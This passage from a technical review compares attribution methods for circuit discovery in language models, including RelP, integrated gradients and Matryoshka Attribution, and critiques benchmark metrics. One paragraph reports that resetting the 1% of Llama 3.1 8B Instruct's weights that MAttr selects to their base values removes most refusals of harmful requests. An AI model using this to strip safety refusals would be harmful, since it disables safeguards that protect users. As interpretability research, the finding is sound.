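$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. With $d_i$ as the direction of feature $i$, the activation is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant and a remainder:

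$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Keeping it in the sum leaves the model's output unchanged, and it gets its own score as an "error node". An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry much more information than a single feature.

RelP needs no new rule for features, because the sum is linear. If $\rho$ holds the propagation coefficients for $x$, the coefficient of feature $i$ is $d_i^\top\rho$, and the scores add up to the score of the whole vector:

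$$(x^{\text{patch}} - x^{\text{orig}})^\top\rho = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{orig}}\big)\,d_i^\top\rho + \big(\varepsilon^{\text{patch}} - \varepsilon^{\text{orig}}\big)^\top\rho$$

The experiment covered the three agreement structures that contain a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. They ran IG with ten steps. They grew the circuits by gradually lowering the score threshold, and measured faithfulness and completeness at each size.

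With all features and error nodes available, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as IG's. RelP did better on neuron circuits, and on feature circuits without attention and MLP error nodes. Error nodes can supply what the chosen features lack, so removing them probably makes the choice of features matter more. Under either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance, so those 100 features don't explain the behaviour by themselves.

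The evaluation's design makes any advantage of RelP hard to detect. The evaluation left out the first third of each circuit, as Marks and colleagues did, because early components often respond to particular words that may not occur in both sets of examples. But attribution patching's errors in this model are mostly in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so this excluded much of the region where a better method could help. The evaluation also compared RelP only with IG, so the result supports replacing ten-step IG with RelP but doesn't show that either is better than the ordinary gradient here.

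### MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, covering all four agreement structures. They used 300 prompt pairs for ranking and 40 others for testing. They built separate circuits from MLP neurons, MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and features from Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for this model. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. For the IG baseline, they integrated over activations in ten steps.

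RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients (IG) in almost all settings. With MLP neurons, RelP's circuits reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness at about 200 nodes. For a six-token prompt, that is roughly one in 14,000 of the 2.75 million available nodes, since the model has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token. RelP also improved faithfulness for MLP outputs and the residual stream. With learned features, it helped slightly on MLP outputs but not on the residual stream.

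The 200 neurons rely on the attention heads, which all keep running because the test ablates only the other MLP neurons. In a prompt such as "The secretaries near the cars", attention has to carry the subject's grammatical number to the last position, but the heads that do this don't count towards the circuit's size. This doesn't affect the comparison between RelP and IG, because both are tested the same way, but it makes circuits of different component types harder to compare.

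The two papers probably use the word "neuron" differently, which may explain why a model with 8 billion parameters needs 200 neurons for nearly all of the behaviour, while Pythia-70M needs 1,500 for half. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier circuit work used the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neuron baseline. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed that earlier set-up, so their neurons are probably output coordinates too. In Llama, switching from output coordinates to neurons in Arora and colleagues' sense made the circuits about 100 times smaller, even with IG.

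Arora and colleagues suggest that the activation function explains this difference. It acts on each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to align with single neurons during training. The down-projection then mixes the neurons, and nothing favours one coordinate of the output over another. The IG scores fit this explanation. They vary more among neurons and include more extreme values, so a few neurons can account for much of the total effect. High-scoring neurons also occur throughout the model, whereas high-scoring coordinates of the MLP output lie mostly in the last two layers.

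The two studies agree fairly well once one allows for this difference in terms.

| Components | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | probably not tested | RelP better |
| Coordinates of MLP outputs and the residual stream | RelP better, if these are the "neurons" | RelP better |
| Learned features | about equal; RelP better without attention and MLP error nodes | RelP slightly better on MLP outputs, no better on the residual stream |

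These results also bear on whether sparse autoencoders are worth training. The main argument for them in circuit work has been that their features give much smaller circuits than neurons do. In Llama, much of that gap came from using output coordinates, and the rest came from the attribution method, since switching to RelP closed it.

Arora and colleagues looked at a circuit of 500 nodes for sentences like the one about the secretaries, and the neurons they inspected also make sense for the task. At the subject and the preposition after it, the important neurons lie mostly in middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17, for example, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last position, the important neurons lie in late layers and respond to whether the coming verb is singular or plural.

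Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison without patch prompts, using a zero baseline for both methods. RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG, whether they tested the circuits with mean ablation or by setting activations to zero. The metric was still the difference between the two verbs' logits, so this version still requires a second answer even though it doesn't require a second prompt.

They also tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, circuits of MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. In both models, neuron circuits came close to circuits of learned features, and enlarging the 2B model's feature dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 entries made little difference. But these tests compare types of component rather than attribution methods, so the evidence that RelP finds better neuron circuits than IG comes from one model and one grammatical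 task.

The task may also suit their version of RelP, which holds attention weights constant. Changing "athlete" to "athletes" changes what a head should copy to the verb's position, but the sentence keeps its structure, so the heads probably attend to much the same places. In IOI, by contrast, the patch changes where the name movers attend. IG used the ordinary backward pass through attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much of RelP's gain came from holding attention weights constant and how much came from the rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates.

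### How the benchmark scores a circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) (Mueller et al., 2025) is a broader test. Its circuit track has 12 combinations of model and task. It tests all four models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) on IOI, and all except GPT-2 on simple multiple-choice questions (MCQA). It also tests Gemma and Llama on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Only Llama is tested on the challenge part of ARC, addition and subtraction.

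The nodes are attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the input. A method can rank the nodes or the edges, where an edge is one node's contribution to the input of a later node. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the patch prompt rather than from a dataset average.

MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the nodes or edges, and combines the results in two ways. If $C_p$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $p$ of the edges, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

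$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{faithfulness}(C_p)\,dp, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_p)\big|\,dp$$

Better circuits have a higher CPR and a lower CMD. The two measures conflict when a circuit outperforms the full model, since a faithfulness of 3, for example, raises both. Edin and colleagues used both measures to test GIM.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) criticise CPR on two grounds in *Matryoshka Attribution*, which has the same first author as the Llama study. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. Second, the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area under the curve is calculated on a linear one, so large circuits dominate the score.

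Compactness is a third proposed measure. For each circuit size, it takes the share of prompt pairs on which the circuit still ranks the right answer above the patch answer. It then averages these shares over the logarithm of the size, which gives small circuits much more weight.

Three hypothetical rankings show how much the measures can disagree. The table assumes that a circuit with a faithfulness of 0 always prefers the patch answer and that one with a faithfulness of 1 or more always prefers the right answer.

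| Faithfulness of the circuits | CPR | CMD | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 up to half of the edges, 1 for the full model | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0 up to 20% of the edges, 4 at 50%, 1 for the full model | 1.85 | 1.55 | 0.17 |

CPR scores the last ranking above the perfect one, although its circuits fail completely until they include a fifth of the model and exaggerate the behaviour beyond that. CMD doesn't have this flaw, but it shares CPR's bias towards large circuits. Half of its area comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the edges, and less than 1% comes from circuits with at most 1% of them. If a ranking's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 with up to 1% of the edges and 1 with 2% or more, its CMD would be only 0.014.

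Compactness is limited because it ignores how large the logit margin between answers is. A circuit that puts "Mary" 0.01 logits above the alternative counts the same as one that puts it 3 logits above.

### RelP and the ordinary gradient tie on the benchmark

Arora and colleagues ran RelP on MIB's Llama 3.1 tasks and compared its CMD with the values Mueller and colleagues had published for other methods. A lower CMD is better. The methods in the table score edges or the flow of information along them, except for the random baseline and the two methods marked "nodes".

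| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, average activation as baseline | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, patch prompt as baseline | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
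| IG over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| IG over inputs, nodes | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP and attribution patching with a patch prompt both average 0.08 on the benchmark. Averaging the rounded entries in the table gives 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for attribution patching, a difference too small to mean anything. Arora and colleagues conclude that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark, with the best score on three tasks and the second best on the other two, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim.

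RelP leads outright only on ARC Challenge. It ties with three other methods on IOI and with both versions of IG on arithmetic. Attribution patching leads on MCQA. On ARC Easy, attribution patching and IG over inputs tie for first at 0.11, and RelP is third.

The procedure also favoured RelP, because Arora and colleagues put its backward pass into two existing methods, attribution patching and multi-step IG over inputs, and reported whichever variant did best. They don't specify which one did. If it was the multi-step variant, RelP lost its advantage in compute. They averaged RelP's results over three random seeds but don't report how much the results varied between seeds.

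On this evidence, RelP is roughly level with the ordinary gradient on MIB and slightly ahead of IG over inputs. This is surprising given how much better RelP predicted activation patching on IOI. Part of the explanation may be that the benchmark is too easy, since four methods score 0.01 on IOI and three score 0.00 on arithmetic. CMD's bias towards large circuits may also hide differences. To get a good CMD, a method mostly needs to keep every important edge out of the bottom half of its ranking, whereas to find the 200 neurons that matter among 2.75 million, it must rank the top neurons very accurately.

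The choice of baseline also makes a big difference to attribution patching, which averages 0.15 with mean activations and 0.08 with a patch prompt. For a researcher who still uses mean activations, switching to a matched patch prompt takes less work than writing LRP rules, and on these tasks it improves the circuits as much as switching to RelP would.

### Training the scores directly

RelP, IG and attribution patching each compute scores with a fixed formula. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, instead trains the scores so that the resulting circuits perform well. It starts every component's score at zero and repeats the following steps.

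1. Draw a prompt pair and a random circuit size $k$.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. The weight of component $i$ is $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, and a simple search finds the constant $c$ that gives the right total.
3. Run the model with every component set to a mixture of its normal value, with weight $\alpha_i$, and its value on the patch prompt, with weight $1 - \alpha_i$.
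4. Compute the metric, pass its gradient back to the scores and adjust them to raise it.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For $k = 1$ their weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and for $k = 2$ they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger $k$ raises every weight but never changes their order. One set of scores therefore gives circuits of all sizes, each contained in the next.

Earlier methods that learn which components to keep need a separate training run for each circuit size and an extra penalty to keep the circuit small. Arora, Acharya and colleagues ran two such methods at many sizes and combined the results. This took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr and still produced worse circuits.

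The training step has a close connection to attribution patching. With ordinary gradient descent, the change in each score is proportional to

$$\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,(g_i - \bar g), \qquad g_i = \big(n_i - n_i^{\text{patch}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial n_i}$$

where $\bar g$ is a weighted average of $g$ over all components. Apart from its sign, $g_i$ is the attribution patching score. The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ is largest at a weight of 0.5, so training concentrates on components near the cutoff for the current size.

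On the first step all the scores are equal, so all the components move together between their patch and normal values. Averaged over random sizes, that step gives a form of IG that puts the most weight on the middle of the path. Later steps differ from IG because the low-ranked components mostly have their patch values by then. The gradient therefore shows how much a component matters when much of the rest of the model is missing, as it is in a circuit test. RelP and attribution patching instead take their coefficients from the complete model.

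### What the leaderboard score means

MAttr is first on MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its edge circuits have an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry, and its lead over the runner-up ranges from 46% to 343% depending on the model and task. In the MAttr paper's own tests on public data, the method also beat every baseline tested by a statistically significant margin, for both nodes and edges.

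MAttr's training objective is almost the same as the CPR metric. CPR averages the circuit's logit difference over circuit sizes on a linear scale, and MAttr maximises the logit difference at sizes drawn uniformly. Comparing methods on CPR therefore puts those that don't train on it at a disadvantage.

A CPR of 5.6 also means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, which can't be smaller than the distance of average faithfulness from 1, so the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6. That is far worse than the 0.74 for a random order on Llama. The runner-up's CMD would be at least 0.95. These circuits include components that strongly promote the right answer and leave out those that suppress it, so they are a poor guide to how the whole model produces its output.

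This problem comes more from the objective than from the method. MAttr accepts any differentiable loss, so one could train the scores to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it. One could also build a separate circuit for each metric, for example by keeping the opposing components in the circuit for CMD.

MAttr's leaderboard lead over ten-step IG mostly disappears on compactness, which measures how small a circuit can be while still giving the right answer. MAttr does better than IG for some types of component and slightly worse for others. Sampling small circuit sizes more often during training puts MAttr ahead of IG on compactness but lowers its CPR.

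An experiment on model weights gives better evidence that training finds something gradients miss. Arora, Acharya and colleagues scored the weight differences between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its base model to find those responsible for refusing harmful requests. Resetting the 1% of weights chosen by MAttr to their base values removed most refusals and lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 74.7 to 71.7. Resetting the 1% chosen by a gradient method lowered the score to 47.5. MAttr separated refusal from instruction following even though its training rewarded only answers to harmful requests. The experiment didn't include an LRP method.

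### How LRP methods compare with trained scores

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, Arora, Acharya and colleagues ran several LRP methods themselves. MAttr beat baselines including RelP, AttnLRP and GIM on CPR. Their version of RelP holds attention weights constant, but they also introduce a variant, RelP+QK, that lets the ordinary gradient flow through queries and keys. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already treated attention this way, so their original experiments correspond to RelP+QK, not to what the later paper calls RelP.

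The methods rank attention heads mostly alike, but the weaker gradient methods rank MLP blocks differently from MAttr. AttnLRP and activation patching, which are among the stronger baselines, rank the components much as MAttr does. The difference over MLP blocks fits the IOI correlations, in which attribution patching was also weakest for MLP outputs. If the ordinary gradient fails mainly in MLP blocks, the rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates are likely to matter more for these circuits than the choice of attention rule.

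Another strong baseline, expected gradients, weakens the argument that RelP saves compute. It picks one random point along the path for each prompt pair, rather than several, and averages over the pairs. With enough pairs, this estimates the same average as using several points, but with only one backward pass per pair. RelP's tenfold saving therefore applies to accurate scores for a single prompt, but not necessarily to averages over hundreds of prompts.

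The choice of IG variant also matters less here than it should in theory. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that conductance and IG over inputs give very similar results on MIB, and they infer that activations change at a fairly steady rate along the integration path.

The compute for ranking heads and MLP blocks on one task was as follows.

| Method | Prompt pairs or training steps | Backward passes for each | Total backward passes |
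|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, RelP, AttnLRP or GIM | 100–1,000 | 1 | 100–1,000 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1 | 100–1,000 |
| IG, ten steps | 100–1,000 | 10 | 1,000–10,000 |
| MAttr | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Earlier mask learning, one circuit size | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

With at least a few hundred prompt pairs, training takes no more backward passes than RelP. MAttr used 5,000 training steps for edges, neurons and learned features. These totals exclude the search for good training settings. For heads and MLP blocks, only the learning rate needed tuning, and a wide range of values worked. For neurons, the optimiser's default settings produced worse compactness than IG until Arora, Acharya and colleagues raised a constant in the optimiser from 0.00000001 to 0.01. RelP has no training settings, but someone has to choose its propagation rules.

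MAttr also gives one set of scores for a whole dataset. RelP can score a single prompt, so researchers can check whether the model handles two prompts differently before averaging their scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues list prompt-specific scores as future work.

Trained scores carry over between related tasks. A ranking that MAttr learned on subtraction also worked well for addition and for calculations with months, and gave high scores to two of the same attention heads in layers 15 and 16 of Llama. This suggests that the ranking does not merely exploit quirks of one dataset.

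The most important comparison for RelP, against trained scores on the components where it has done best, has not yet been made. Arora, Acharya and colleagues extended MIB to single neurons and learned features in Llama 3.1 8B and added the four agreement tasks. MAttr had the highest CPR there for every type of component. But the only LRP method they ran on neurons and features was AttnLRP, which treats attention quite differently from the version of RelP that found the 200 agreement neurons. Adding RelP to those runs would provide the missing comparison.

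## Tracing connections and judging what the circuit shows

To see how important neurons work together, we need more than a list of them. We need to know which earlier neurons drive each later one and how much of that influence reaches the output. Arora and colleagues extended RelP from single neurons to pairs to measure these connections. Knowing the connections makes a circuit easier to read as an explanation, and it also raises the question of how much a circuit found this way tells us about a task.

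### Scoring a connection

To score a connection, Arora and colleagues use RelP with a zero baseline but put the value of a later neuron in the metric's place. For a source neuron $s$ and a target neuron $t$ with activations $v_s$ and $v_t$,

$$e_{s\to t} = v_s\,\frac{\partial \tilde v_t}{\partial v_s}$$

where $\tilde v_t$ is the target's value in the replacement model. The result is the part of the target's activation that comes from the source.

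These scores are in units of the target's activation, so one can't compare them across targets. A source may supply most of a neuron that hardly affects the answer. Arora and colleagues therefore divide by the target's activation, which gives a share, and multiply by the target's own relevance $R_t$:

$$\text{flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{e_{s\to t}}{v_t}\,R_t$$

Since $R_t = v_t\,\rho_t$, where $\rho_t$ is the target's propagation coefficient, the activation $v_t$ cancels and the flow equals $e_{s\to t}\,\rho_t$. This is the amount of the metric that passes from the source through the target. Dividing it by the metric gives a share of the output.

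The conversion also corrects the sign. Neurons in a gated MLP can have strongly negative activations and still support the answer. Suppose a target has an activation of −2 and a relevance of 2, and a source contributes −1 to that activation. The source makes the target more negative, which supports the answer, so the flow is (−1 ÷ −2) × 2 = +1 even though the connection score is −1.

### Direct and total effects

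A source can affect a target directly or through neurons in the layers between them. An ordinary backward pass adds up the relevance from both kinds of path, so it counts some of it twice.

Suppose neuron S has an activation of 2. Each unit of S adds 0.5 directly to neuron T and 1 to neuron M, and each unit of M adds 1.5 to T. M's activation is then 2, and T's is 1 + 3 = 4. Let T's relevance be 2.

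| Flow | Direct effects only | Total effects |
|---|---|---|
| S to T | 0.5 | 2 |
| M to T | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 3.5 |

The direct effects into T add up to exactly T's relevance, but the total effects add up to more because they count the path from S through M towards both the S-to-T and M-to-T connections. The total-effects column would also make the connection from S to T look stronger than the one from M to T, although most of S's contribution reaches T through M.

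Arora and colleagues isolate direct effects by blocking the gradient at the MLPs between source and target. The gradient can still flow along the residual stream and through attention heads, so a "direct" connection may pass through several heads. Because their version of RelP holds the attention weights constant, the measured connection includes only what those heads copy.

Scoring connections takes much more computation than scoring neurons, because each target needs its own backward pass, while a single backward pass from the metric scores every neuron. Arora and colleagues note that their code runs these passes one after another and makes poor use of the hardware.

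### How well the connections hold up

The scores were tested on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The analysis started from the 1,000 highest-scoring MLP neurons to keep the number of pairs manageable. Only the connections with the largest flows were kept, and any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections was dropped. The comparison included RelP with and without blocking, and IG over inputs with ten steps.

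RelP with blocking did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues call this 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of the 500,000 they give as the maximum. That maximum is right, since a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs. The 10% may come from counting each pair in both directions, although influence runs only forward through the model. The true share is probably above 20%, because neurons in the same layer can't influence each other and a later token can't influence an earlier one.

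Either way, the graph averages 100 incoming connections per neuron, far too many for a person to read. The neurons were much easier to narrow down, as about 200 of them gave nearly perfect faithfulness on the same task.

RelP with blocking scores higher than RelP without it, which is good evidence for using direct effects because nothing else differs between the two. Its advantage over IG is harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues describe no blocking for the IG baseline, so IG's lower score may come from counting indirect paths rather than from the gradients. Running IG with the same blocking would separate the two explanations.

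It is also unclear how strictly the test checks individual connections. The ablation formula sets neurons to their average values and has no term for a connection between two neurons that both stay in the circuit. If the experiment ablated only the neurons left out of the circuit, it measured how well connection scores select neurons, and a circuit could do well even if many of its connections were wrong.

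### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To see whether such a graph is readable, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Reaching the answer, Austin, seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found both steps in another model by using cross-layer transcoders, which replace the model's MLPs with learned features. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary neurons would show similar steps.

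The question has no natural patch prompt, so they used a zero baseline. The metric was the sum of the five largest next-token logits, and they kept every neuron whose relevance was at least 0.5% of that sum. This left 257 neurons, whose relevances add up to at least 128% of the metric. The total can exceed 100% because neurons in successive layers pass on the same relevance, so it is counted more than once.

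The threshold admits only positive scores, so the circuit excludes neurons that work against the answer. With a sum of logits and a zero baseline, general-purpose neurons can score highly. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, and removed them by hand.

To interpret the rest, they used descriptions of each neuron that a language model had written from examples of text that activates it. From the 257 neurons, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). The order of the layers fits the two-step story. The Dallas neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the Texas neurons in layers 6 and 21, and the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31, the last two in the model.

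Arora and colleagues call it striking that their groups match those of Lindsey and colleagues. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their descriptions and already knew which groups the earlier study had found. Some labels also fit loosely. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The remaining 234 neurons, 91% of the circuit, are in none of the groups.

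Steering gives better evidence because it changes the model. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a single factor between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's top prediction. For five of the six groups, the prediction changed in a way that fits the label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state instead.

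Only steering the "state" group left the top prediction unchanged. The word may not matter much here, since a question about a capital and Dallas points to Austin even without it. So a high relevance score didn't guarantee that a group could change the answer. The steering factor also differs between groups, and a factor of −4 is a much larger change than switching a neuron off. Steering random groups of the same size by the same factors would show how often such large changes alter the answer anyway.

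A test on a single neuron is more convincing because it covers 50 questions of the same form. Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, by factors from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model thus seems to have the state available as an intermediate result, and the neuron helps with the second step.

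### Checking roles against known labels

In another case study, Arora and colleagues traced the circuit for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then looked for neurons whose relevance depended on the last digit of the sum, without relying on descriptions. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a neuron scores higher on a random sum with a given last digit than on a random sum without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 or 1 mean the score separates the two kinds of sum almost perfectly.

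For each possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron had an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. One neuron in layer 28 reached 0.998 for sums ending in 2. The divisors 3 and 7 served as controls, since a model that adds in base 10 has no obvious use for the remainders they leave. For these divisors, AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Besides 10, only 2 and 5, which both divide 10, had neurons with a clear role of their own.

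The automatic descriptions mostly missed these roles. For example, one layer-28 neuron tracks sums ending in 7, but its description is about the format of years in texts on US presidents, with examples that happen to end in 7. Selecting neurons by description, as in the Dallas case, would probably have missed it.

### Do different prompts and tasks give different circuits?

Tracing a single prompt can't show whether the model uses the same neurons for other examples of the task, or whether it uses those neurons for everything. Li and Subramani used RelP and IG over inputs to test both properties, which they call consistency and specificity.

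They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge parts of ARC. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. They did this once for MLP neurons and once for attention heads and whole MLP blocks. They call the heads and blocks "components", but these are labelled "heads and blocks" in the table because "component" also has a wider sense.

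They measured three things:

- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Necessity** is the accuracy lost by setting the task's circuit to zero, minus the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the original accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is removed.

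| | Heads and blocks, IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples but are barely specific to a task. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but only about one in 25 neurons in an example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. This pattern holds for both attribution methods and also with mean ablation.

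Heads and blocks show low specificity because every task relies on the MLP blocks, so taking the top 10% of 234 units leaves little room for task-specific circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, IG's circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing those would disable almost any task, so the gap could hardly be large. RelP's gap averages 5.4 points, but it is about 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three.

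Some units are nevertheless specific to one task. Li and Subramani split each pair of IG circuits into a shared part and parts specific to one task, using only heads and blocks that appeared in every example's circuit. When they removed the part specific to addition, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For the other five tasks, removing the specific part reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

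In Llama 3.2 3B, IG's circuits for all six tasks share 17 units, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head puts 76% of its attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common pattern in heads that are doing nothing in particular. Another attends to the informative words whatever the task, with 47% of its attention on the names in IOI and 34% on the digits in addition. Such heads are useful to the model, but their presence in a circuit reveals little about how the model solves a particular task.

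### Why averages can miss the mechanism

IOI is an exception to the pattern for neurons. Removing its neuron circuit leaves the model's accuracy on IOI unchanged.

An experiment by Li and Subramani with learned features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recur in at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

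A circuit built from what examples have in common can leave out the step that produces the answer. For tasks like IOI, one could group examples by the name the model should give before looking for recurring neurons. The agreement task avoids much of this problem because its answers fall into only two groups, singular and plural. This may be one reason its neuron circuits are so small.

Learned features didn't resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity. Under IG, their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. They were about as specific as neurons. The feature circuits had 226 units on average, compared with 2,242 for the neuron circuits, but much of that difference arose because Li and Subramani took 10% of all neurons but only 10% of the features whose activations differed between the two prompts.

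### When two methods find different circuits

RelP and IG often select different units. The rank correlation between their scores for heads and blocks averages 0.36, but it ranges from 0.13 to 0.42 in the Gemma models and from 0.39 to 0.61 in the Llama models. Li and Subramani describe this as correlating IG's scores with the magnitude of RelP's scores. If IG's scores kept their signs, a unit that both methods score as strongly negative would rank last for IG but high for RelP, which would lower the correlation even though the methods agree.

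The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Between circuits from different attribution methods, it averages 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. For heads and blocks, the attribution method affects the circuit more than the task does, since IG's circuits for two different tasks have an average index of 0.56.

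The figure for neurons is lower but shows stronger agreement relative to chance. Two random sets that each contain 10% of the units would have an index of about 0.05, so 0.23 is four or five times chance. Neuron circuits contain around 1% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B, and random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.005, so 0.16 is more than 30 times chance. Two equally large circuits with an index of 0.16 share 28% of their neurons.

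The methods also select different parts of the model. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of IG's circuit and 19% of RelP's. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks generally lie in later layers than IG's. This is expected because the half-rule and the constant attention weights both tend to lower the scores of early units. The differences between the circuits may therefore come as much from these two choices as from replacing the gradient in general.

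At the neuron level, removing either method's circuit damages the task about equally, with necessities of 0.49 and 0.50. This doesn't show that both circuits are complete, or that the model has two separate mechanisms. Suppose a model passes a signal through components A, B, C and D in turn, and one method selects A and B while the other selects C and D. Removing either circuit stops the signal, even though the two share no components and each is only part of the mechanism.

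Alternatively, removing the shared 28% of neurons may cause most of the damage, while the rest contribute little. Li and Subramani's technique for comparing tasks could settle this. One would separately remove the neurons that both methods chose, those that only RelP chose and those that only IG chose, and compare each result with that of removing a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani tested only removal, but measuring faithfulness would also help, because in the example above neither pair could carry the signal alone.

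The necessity scores for heads and blocks, 0.56 for IG and 0.11 for RelP, can't be compared fairly because IG's circuits are too large to match with a random set. The random set should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it, but IG's circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks in every model and task. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the random set would need 24 MLP blocks and only two remain. Having fewer MLP blocks probably makes the random set less harmful to remove and so raises IG's score. RelP's circuits in the Gemma models leave enough blocks for a proper match. Their necessity of about 0.1 means that removing them is only slightly more harmful than removing random heads and blocks of the same types.

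If removing a circuit hurts the model's performance on a task, that is evidence only that the model relies on something in the circuit. Calling it *the* circuit for the task also requires evidence that it can perform the task by itself and that another reasonable method wouldn't have chosen a different circuit.

### Removing weights

Pruning comes closer to testing whether a set is enough, because it removes the low-scoring parts and checks whether the rest still works. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP to score individual weights in Llama and OPT models. Each term in the 0-rule's sum belongs to one weight, so the relevance passing along a connection can serve as its weight's score. In the earlier example of a unit with three inputs, the weight of 3 on input A would score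 6.

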